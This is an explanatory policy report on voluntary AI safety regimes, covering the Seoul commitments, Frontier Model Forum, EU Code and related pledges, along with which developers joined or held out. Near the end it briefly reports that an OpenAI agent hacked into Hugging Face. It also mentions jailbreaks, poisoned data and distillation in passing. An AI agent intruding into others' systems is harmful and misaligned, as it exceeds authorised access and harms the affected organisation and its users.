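# Which AI developers join voluntary safety regimes and which hold out

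## What it means to join a voluntary safety regime

A voluntary safety regime is a shared set of safety commitments that AI developers may accept or decline. A government, an industry body, or both may run it. Several have appeared since 2023, and most concern frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. Developers typically agree to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the trained parameters (the weights) from theft, and publish some information about what the models can do and where they fail. A signatory is a company listed by the body running the regime as having accepted all or part of the regime's text.

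Joining a safety regime is voluntary, but a developer may also face a law on the same subject that binds it whether or not it joins. Such a law is a legal backstop to the regime. The United States had no such law when developers made the first pledges in July 2023. The European Union now has one, so its regime works quite differently from the others.

### The developers

Twelve companies matter most in the rest of this report. As of late 2026, the table shows each company's home country, since some regimes are national, and its practice on releasing open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it once other people have copies.

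| Developer | Home country | Models and weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Makes ChatGPT; sells its leading models as a service and has released smaller open-weight ones |
| Anthropic | United States | Makes Claude; no open-weight models |
| Google | United States | Keeps the weights of its Gemini models; releases the smaller Gemma models openly |
| Microsoft | United States | Sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and trains its own, including the open-weight Phi family |
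| Amazon | United States | Sells its Nova models through its cloud and keeps the weights |
| Meta | United States | Made its name with the open-weight Llama family; keeps the weights of its strongest models |
| xAI | United States | Elon Musk's developer, SpaceXAI in some 2026 sources; has released older Grok models openly, not the current ones |
| Nvidia | United States | Chip-maker that also trains the open-weight Nemotron models |
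| Mistral | France | Releases many open-weight models and keeps some for paying customers |
| DeepSeek | China | Releases its main models as open weights |
| Alibaba | China | Releases much of its Qwen family openly and keeps some of the strongest versions |
| Zhipu | China | Releases open-weight GLM models; also trades as Z.ai |

Meta's entry has changed the most. In May 2024 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, was still promoting Llama 3 as a "state-of-the-art open source model" in his statement for the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Meta has not given up open-weight releases altogether. But its most capable models, announced on 12 October 2026, are available only through its programming interface and its coding product, according to Mobile Computing Today's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full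 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats the White House commitments as the first major ones that top AI companies made to governments. President Biden convened the first seven companies on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

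AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the policy archive's copy of the fact sheet for the first round, lists eight undertakings. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect unreleased weights and make it easy for outsiders to report security flaws. The remaining undertakings were to mark AI-generated content, report capabilities and limitations publicly, study harms to society such as bias, and build AI for problems like cancer and climate change. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the promises as a "bridge to government action", and the companies meant to keep them until regulation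 on the same issues came into force. Biden later issued an executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, but nobody formally undid the companies' promises.

How much a company takes on by signing depends on which models the commitments cover. The July commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company like Salesforce could have signed and had very few obligations until its models overtook OpenAI's. For the September group, as Wang and colleagues point out, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

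The same researchers split the eight undertakings into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own published material, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

These scores measure disclosure, so a zero may mean only that a company published nothing, and security teams have decent reasons not to reveal their defences. Apart from their commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. But the White House had not set up any monitoring either, so the public had no good way to tell which companies kept their word.

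### Four regimes

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with 16 companies at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. A company joins at a government's invitation, and the UK government publishes the list of companies that have joined.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit founded in 2023. Its members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it. The Forum admits companies that apply and meet its published criteria.

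China's AI Industry Alliance, a national industry body, launched its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 with 17 Chinese companies. A company joins by signing the shared text through the Alliance.

Independent experts wrote the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. A provider (in EU law, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) joins by emailing a signed form to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

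These regimes differ in who may join, and the Frontier Model Forum is the most selective. According to a September 2024 copy of its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publish guidelines for assessing their risks, and commit to three years of financial support. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The EU Code is open to any provider of a general-purpose model, and companies far from the frontier have signed it.

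The promises also differ. Under the Seoul text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which severe risks the company tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The Chinese signatories promise safety teams, testing before release, data protection and disclosure, but they do not promise to hold a model back (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, 2024). Forum members must have review processes that could delay or suspend a release.

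The EU Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", EU law's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

Companies that join a voluntary safety regime mainly gain reputation. The Chinese signatories are open about this and describe self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community". Forum members also get workshops, a channel for sharing information about risks and a say in how the Forum runs. Only the EU Code offers a legal benefit. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can use adherence to the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. They also sit on a taskforce,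 chaired by the AI Office, that works out how to apply the Code.

A member that fails to meet its commitments usually faces few consequences. The Seoul text contains no penalty, the Chinese companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" without naming anybody who would carry it out, and the Forum's admission page doesn't cover expulsion. Before the Seoul companies signed, four developers had agreed at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

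In the EU, the consequences come from the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Code neither replaces the Act nor exempts anyone from it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. Releasing a model under an open licence does not automatically free its developer from these duties. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, for information about safety and security measures, and in October it was reviewing their replies. It has not named the companies, and a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law. A developer that declines the Code must still satisfy the Act some other way, whereas the Seoul text itself has no comparable legal backing.

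Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, to decide which developers a backstop covers. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore over the EU threshold but at half the threshold in the two states.

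### Refusing, not being invited, and having no relevant model

A list of signatories gives no reason for the names that are missing, and there are at least three quite different ones.

A hold-out is a developer that could have joined a regime but refused or stayed out. Meta is a hold-out from the EU Code. It provides general-purpose models and could have signed, but it announced in July 2025 that it would not. It was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026.

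A developer's absence from a voluntary regime is not evidence of its attitude to safety if it was never eligible or invited. Alibaba, for example, was absent from the White House commitments, but the administration chose whom to convene and convened no Chinese company. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes the first 15 signatories as "leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British.

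A company with no relevant model counts as absent from a regime rather than as a hold-out. Apple, for example, is on neither of the 2023 White House lists, but it had no generative AI product of its own on the market that year. It signed the commitments in July 2024, after the launch of Apple Intelligence. A company becomes a hold-out if it has a relevant model and still stays out of a regime that would accept it.

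A developer is a joiner or a holdout only in relation to a particular regime. Meta, for example, signed the White House and Seoul commitments but refused to sign the EU Code. It is also absent from a Chinese industry pledge, which has only Chinese signatories.

A list of signatories does not show whether the companies missing from it refused to sign. On 9 November 2026 ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed a declaration on AI safety organised by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google and Meta did not. Both could be hold-outs, but to establish that we would need to know whether they were shown the text and how they replied.

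## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments. The two most important promises were to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, and to stop work on any model that the company could not make safe enough. Twelve of the companies had published a framework by December 2025, and some of the best-known have since weakened what they say about stopping work.

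### What the companies promised

The text, in AGORA's copy, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage risks | I | Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release, and consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" |
| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples |
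| | III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| | V | Keep improving its ability to do all of this |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to keep to paragraphs I–V |
| 3. Be transparent | VII | Publish how it is carrying out paragraphs I–VI, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
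| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics help to assess its models and its framework |

Under Paragraph IV, a company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk that low, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The paragraph makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue developing or deploying theirs.

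The signatories also affirmed eight current best practices, which are almost the same as the White House commitments of 2023. Nine of the first 16 Seoul signatories had already made those commitments, so for them the new parts were the framework, the thresholds and the promise to stop.

The wording gives companies a lot of room in two ways. "Frontier AI" means models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the leaders may have no model that the risk paragraphs cover. The UK government still announced that every signatory would publish a framework. Companies may also change their "approaches" to the three outcomes because the science is young, as long as they tell the public what they changed and why. Whether Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite is consistent with the commitments depends largely on how far that permission goes.

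### The 20 signatories

Sixteen companies signed the commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government added four more on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported.

| Home country | Signed 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |
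| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral | |

Magic is a Californian start-up that wants to reach human-level AI by automating coding and research. MiniMax builds chatbots and multimodal models, and 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee founded, specialises in open models. As of June 2026, the UK government's page for the commitments listed no additions after these four.

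Ten of the twelve developers introduced in the previous section have signed. The other two are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists as "Not Signed". Apple, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent are not among the 20 signatories either. We don't know which companies the two governments invited, so we should call these six absent rather than hold-outs. DeepSeek was little known outside China in May 2024, and it has since made broadly similar promises in China through the AI Industry Alliance. Alibaba was an investor in two of the signatories, Zhipu and MiniMax.

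### Why signing was cheap

The British and South Korean governments collected the signatures before the summit and announced them on its opening day. They mainly emphasized the breadth of the list. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that leading developers from such a wide range of countries had never before accepted the same safety commitments. Host governments need something to announce, and the easiest way to get a long and varied list of names is with a text that requires little of signatories at first. South Korea's role as co-host probably helps explain why two Korean companies signed. It is less clear how the UK chose the four companies that joined later, and its technology ministry did not answer MLex's questions about them.

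Signing changed very little at first for the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and the governments asked for new ones only from companies without one. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". A company that already has a framework has good reason to sign, since its competitors would have to do most of the new work.

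The other companies had almost nine months to write a document. They faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and the two governments assigned nobody to check the results. Each company also sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the thresholds. A company could therefore set a threshold it never expects to reach, or describe one so loosely that outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed it. Keeping the promise to stop might one day be extremely expensive, but the promise takes effect only when the company itself concludes that its safeguards have failed.

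In the UK government's announcement, several people who welcomed the commitments expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

Still, the deadline seems to have had some effect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covered three frameworks in its first review in August 2024. By March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11. Some companies might have published frameworks anyway, since regulation was on its way in Europe, but it is hard to explain so many new ones so quickly without the commitments.

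### Who published a framework

| Delivery | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework listed by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI (marked as a beta, since replaced by version 2) |
| Draft listed by March 2025, final version later | xAI |
| Published between March and December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

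xAI's framework was still marked as a draft in METR's list of March 2025. The final version carries the date 20 August 2025, about six months after the deadline. Nvidia was late too, but it had signed only three days before the summit, and the same excuse is open to MiniMax and 01.AI.

IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. Both had promised a framework for severe risks. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as the kind of framework they promised.

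Inflection's failure to publish is the most awkward of the six because its co-founder, Reid Hoffman, said in the May 2024 announcement that he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. According to METR, Inflection still had no published framework in December 2025.

That makes 12 of 20 signatories, or 60%. This count is almost a year old, but the available evidence from 2026 does not change it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and found that Mistral and Zhipu had still not published. Unless one of the other six has published since December, the share is still 60% in late 2026.

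Nine of the 11 American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). None of the three Chinese signatories has published one.

Mistral has offered a partial explanation for its poor safety marks in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the company responded to a failing grade from the institute by arguing that the index penalises open-weight developers. Mistral said that businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can build in the controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about the index, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. Mistral knew it released open weights when it promised one, and Meta and Nvidia have written theirs despite also releasing plenty of open weights.

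Stricter counts give a lower figure. The Midas Project (2025), a technology industry watchdog, checked the first 16 signatories shortly after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. By METR's count, six of the 16 had no framework for severe risks. The other four of the ten, including Meta and xAI, must then have published something incomplete.

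The share of companies with a framework will also become a weaker measure of the effect of voluntary promises. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and the EU requires providers of the most capable models to manage the same risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks before the Future of Life Institute's 2026 review, which links those frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. If Inflection or IBM publishes a framework in 2027, we may not be able to tell whether the Seoul promise influenced the decision.

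### What the frameworks contain

A published framework may still leave out much of what the company agreed to in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six did both: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, G42's and Microsoft's. Cohere's did neither. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had a framework that covered both parts of the commitment "not to develop or deploy".

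Three of the 12 frameworks (Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's) had no capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. This does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk or by where it deploys the model. But outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is harder without a stated capability to test for.

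*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

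These are low scores against a demanding standard, and the researchers, who work at the AI risk non-profit SaferAI, accept that this may be natural for such a young field. They also scored what companies wrote down, so a company with good practices but a thin document would score badly. Their more useful finding for the Seoul promise is that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who has the final say. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measure their models' risk relative to models competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules.

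xAI's framework shows how much depends on the reader. METR includes it among the nine with conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute complains that no procedure in it connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, which would make the thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR was recording whether the relevant language exists, while the institute's reviewers were asking whether it would constrain anybody. For the promise in paragraph IV the institute's question is the better one, but it also calls for more judgement, and the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk from AI.

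### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, a report that describes what a model can do and how the developer tested it. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) called this a breach of promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a short model card about a month after the release. It would not tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model.

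PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, responded with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians backed it. PauseAI (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and accused Google of breaking three Seoul promises: to test models before deployment with input from independent evaluators, to be open with the public about that testing, and to disclose whether governments had taken part. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, warned in a statement quoted by TIME that there could be "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treated the commitments as optional. The signatories wanted Google to set a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations of its future models.

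Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. A spokesperson told Fortune that the British institute and other outside testers help check the safety of its models, including Gemini 2.5. But the company confirmed to reporters that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

Google did not promise in Seoul to show its models to a British institute before release, so the complaint about testing is weaker than it looks. Paragraph I says companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Some developers had promised to give the British institute access before release at Bletchley Park, six months earlier. Google did have to assess the model's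 risks before deployment, but the critics' evidence concerned outside testing and publication, and Google may well have done its own tests in time.

Paragraph VII, on openness with the public, sets no deadline, so Google can argue that a company that publishes its results a month after release has still complied. The text supports that reading, but the delay goes against its spirit, because by then people are already using the model and an outsider who finds a serious gap in the testing can no longer prevent the release.

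The critics have a much stronger case under paragraph VIII, which requires signatories to explain how, "if at all", outside actors such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google could have answered that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it declined to answer when journalists asked and gave an explanation only about five months after the release. Google could argue that paragraph VIII has no deadline either, but that argument would excuse almost any delay. It is probably fairest to say that Google did not keep this promise between March and August and then partly made up for it.

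The commitments name no body to hear complaints, so no one had the authority to settle the dispute. It consisted of press reports, an open letter and a spokesperson's statement, and Google remained a signatory. By signing, Google had at least given its critics specific wording to hold it to.

### Anthropic's policy rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026, with four smaller revisions since. Version 3.0 replaced version 2.2, which set conditions for halting both development and deployment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic turned binding promises about its own conduct into "recommendations for industry-wide safety" in the new version, including the decision to consider a pause, and stated explicitly that it does not commit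 to following them on its own. Anthropic thus in effect dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. With Anthropic, they make up four of the six companies whose frameworks covered both development and deployment in METR's comparison. Some of the weakening predates that comparison. In its February 2025 framework, issued just before the Paris deadline, Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones.

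As of 2026, Anthropic says publicly that it would support a pause under certain conditions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development. By the institute's account, however, the option would apply only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. The usual argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the world ends up no safer.

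That argument has some force, but Anthropic and the other signatories accepted the Seoul promise without any such condition. A shared text was also meant to help with this problem, because each company could slow down knowing that its main competitors had made the same promise. By 2026 that assurance was weak, since eight of the 20 signatories had no framework in METR's latest count, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

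Whether Anthropic's rewritten policy breaks the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the permission to change "approaches", which the text describes as "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". On a generous reading, a company may revise anything in those paragraphs, including the promise to stop, as long as it pursues the three outcomes and explains the change. Anthropic would then have a good case, because it published its new policy. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it carries out the paragraphs but must still carry them out. Paragraph IV uses the word "commit" for the promise to stop, and that promise would mean very little if a company could remove it with a public notice.

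The stricter reading seems more plausible, because both governments presented the promise to stop as a central achievement of the summit. On that reading, version 3.0 conflicts with the first part of paragraph IV, which requires a company to set out a process for continuing only if the remaining risk stays below its thresholds. Version 3.0 offers a recommendation that Anthropic does not commit to following, which hardly amounts to such a process. But the rewrite does not by itself break the promise to stop. Anthropic would break that promise only if it concluded that a model's risks were above its thresholds, could not bring them down, and went ahead anyway.

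In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine developers for its safety framework, a B-, while Mistral got an F. Anthropic drew criticism partly because it had published a specific pledge, which outsiders could compare with the version that replaced it. Mistral and Zhipu made the same commitments in Seoul but have not published frameworks that they could be accused of weakening, so the criticism does not show that Anthropic now takes the commitments less seriously than they do.

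## The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum admits companies as members and has no pledge for them to sign. In June 2026 it had six members, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The two newest joined in May 2024. Members publish joint papers on safety practice and share information about threats. The Forum has no published procedure for disciplining a member. We don't know why companies like xAI and Mistral are outside it.

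### The admission rules

An applicant must first show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum compares a model only with those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, and the model can qualify either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. For example, if a developer applies in November 2026, its model must beat everything that was already in wide use in November 2025, but it can be worse than models released since. The Forum deliberately defined frontier models more broadly than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

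A cloud company that mostly sells other developers' models could also qualify by deploying them at scale. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum required them to show that they were building towards frontier models or deploying them, so a company apparently doesn't need to have finished one.

The applicant also needs a safety record. It must publish its guidelines on risk and publicly acknowledge that frontier models endanger public safety and society. It must also provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release. The Frontier Model Forum expects the applicant to support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. The applicant also commits to taking part in workshops and other activities, and to the three years of funding.

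Unlike the Seoul text, the Forum's criteria don't mention thresholds or halting development. But an applicant has to produce evidence before it joins, while a Seoul signatory could promise a framework and write it later. It is hard to tell how much evidence is enough. METR's first review of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three, when the Forum already had six members, so some of them had probably joined with less than a full framework.

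Under the terms the founders announced in 2023, which the technology news site DIGIT reported, existing members decide who joins the Forum, and the Forum determines which models count as frontier. Members could therefore turn away a competitor that believes it meets every rule.

### From four members to six

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they and three other companies made the first White House commitments. AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) linked the Forum to growing scrutiny of the industry from government and society. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement. The Forum then included every company from the first White House group except Inflection.

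*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given by the Forum's executive director to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June, contains the latest dated list of members and names the same six companies. On 10 September, the news list on the Forum's *Publications* page showed no admissions after May 2024. Meta remains a member despite refusing to sign the EU Code, which the other five have signed.

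### What members do

By 10 September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Some deal with narrow technical questions. For example, a March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a developer should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts, and those it should keep private.

Other papers cover the same topics as the Seoul commitments. The Forum published a brief on the components of a safety framework in November 2024 and one on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. All six members had a framework on METR's list by March 2025. Of the 14 Seoul signatories outside the Forum, only six had published one by December. The papers would have made writing a framework easier, but this difference doesn't prove that the Forum's work helped, because the Forum had selected rich companies that already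 published something about risk.

The members' other main activity is sharing information. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share three kinds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Flaws in models | Jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
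| Threats to models | Who is trying to break into a model or manipulate it, and how |
| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or models acting autonomously |

Sharing is voluntary, so a member can sign the agreement and still keep a flaw to itself. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Meserole told Congress that competing companies needed clearer guidance on what information antitrust and export-control law lets them share.

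The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had successfully shared information under the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no figures, and we don't know how many reports the members exchanged, which companies sent them, or how many flaws anyone fixed as a result. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But publishing the number of reports would be fairly harmless, and without it outsiders can't tell whether members share information often or hardly at all.

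There is still a good argument for a private channel. In the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one contributor suggested that a developer's legal and communications staff might let researchers share sensitive safety work with other developers even when they would not approve publishing it.

The Forum has a small budget. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If the six members paid equal fees, the 2025 figure would come to about $500,000 each. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the four founders and several philanthropic donors have supported since late 2023. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a set of 322 questions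 that test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

### Who is outside, and why

xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and every Chinese developer are outside the Forum. Nothing public shows whether any of them applied or whether the members ever approached them, so we shouldn't call them hold-outs. The table separates what is on record from what we can only infer.

| Developer | On record | Possible reason |
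|---|---|---|
| xAI | Final safety framework published in 2025 | Elon Musk has sued OpenAI and may not want to join a body that it helps to run |
| Nvidia | Safety framework published in 2025 | Its models may not pass the 12-month test, and its main business is chips |
| Mistral | No safety framework by June 2026 | It may not meet the rule on published guidelines, or its models may not pass the 12-month test |
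| Chinese developers | The Forum's director has described copying by foreign rivals as a security threat | The members may not trust them, and export controls may limit what they can share |

xAI's absence is the hardest to explain by the published rules. It trains its own leading models and has a framework, although the Future of Life Institute doubts that the framework's thresholds would bind anybody. The members could have the same doubts, or xAI may never have asked to join.

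Open-weight releases probably do not explain why Nvidia and Mistral are absent, since Meta was best known for its open-weight models when the Forum admitted it. When Meta joined, Nick Clegg said that membership would let the company continue its work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem". Nvidia and Mistral are also ambitious. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* reports that Nvidia recruited eight AI companies to develop open frontier models, starting with a base model that it is building with Mistral. But companies often use the word "frontier" in announcements, and a model described that way could still fail the Forum's test.

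The criteria don't exclude any nationality, but the current members seem unlikely to admit DeepSeek. Meserole warned Congress about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs in breach of the provider's terms. The new model gains the stronger one's abilities without its safeguards. He said foreign rivals could use this method to speed up their AI development, and noted that DeepSeek had been accused of using it on American models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published material on distillation in February 2026. Companies won't tell a competitor where their models are vulnerable if they think it is likely to steal from them. This reasoning fits DeepSeek best, and may be unfair to Chinese developers that nobody has accused of anything.

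A company may eventually get some of the benefits of membership without joining. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which it did not name.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Two of the companies outside the Forum, Nvidia and xAI, belong to another industry body, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 to build and share open-source security tools for AI. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes one of these tools, a scanner that checks models for data leaks and jailbreaks. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes another, an Nvidia framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit.

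The launch came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts open models. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* reports that Hugging Face said the guardrails on leading American models had limited their use in its defence. It instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Nvidia cited this as proof that defenders need open models.

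The 37 founding members include Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI (listed as SpaceX), but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta or Mistral. Amazon seems to have joined later, since it appears on the longer list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

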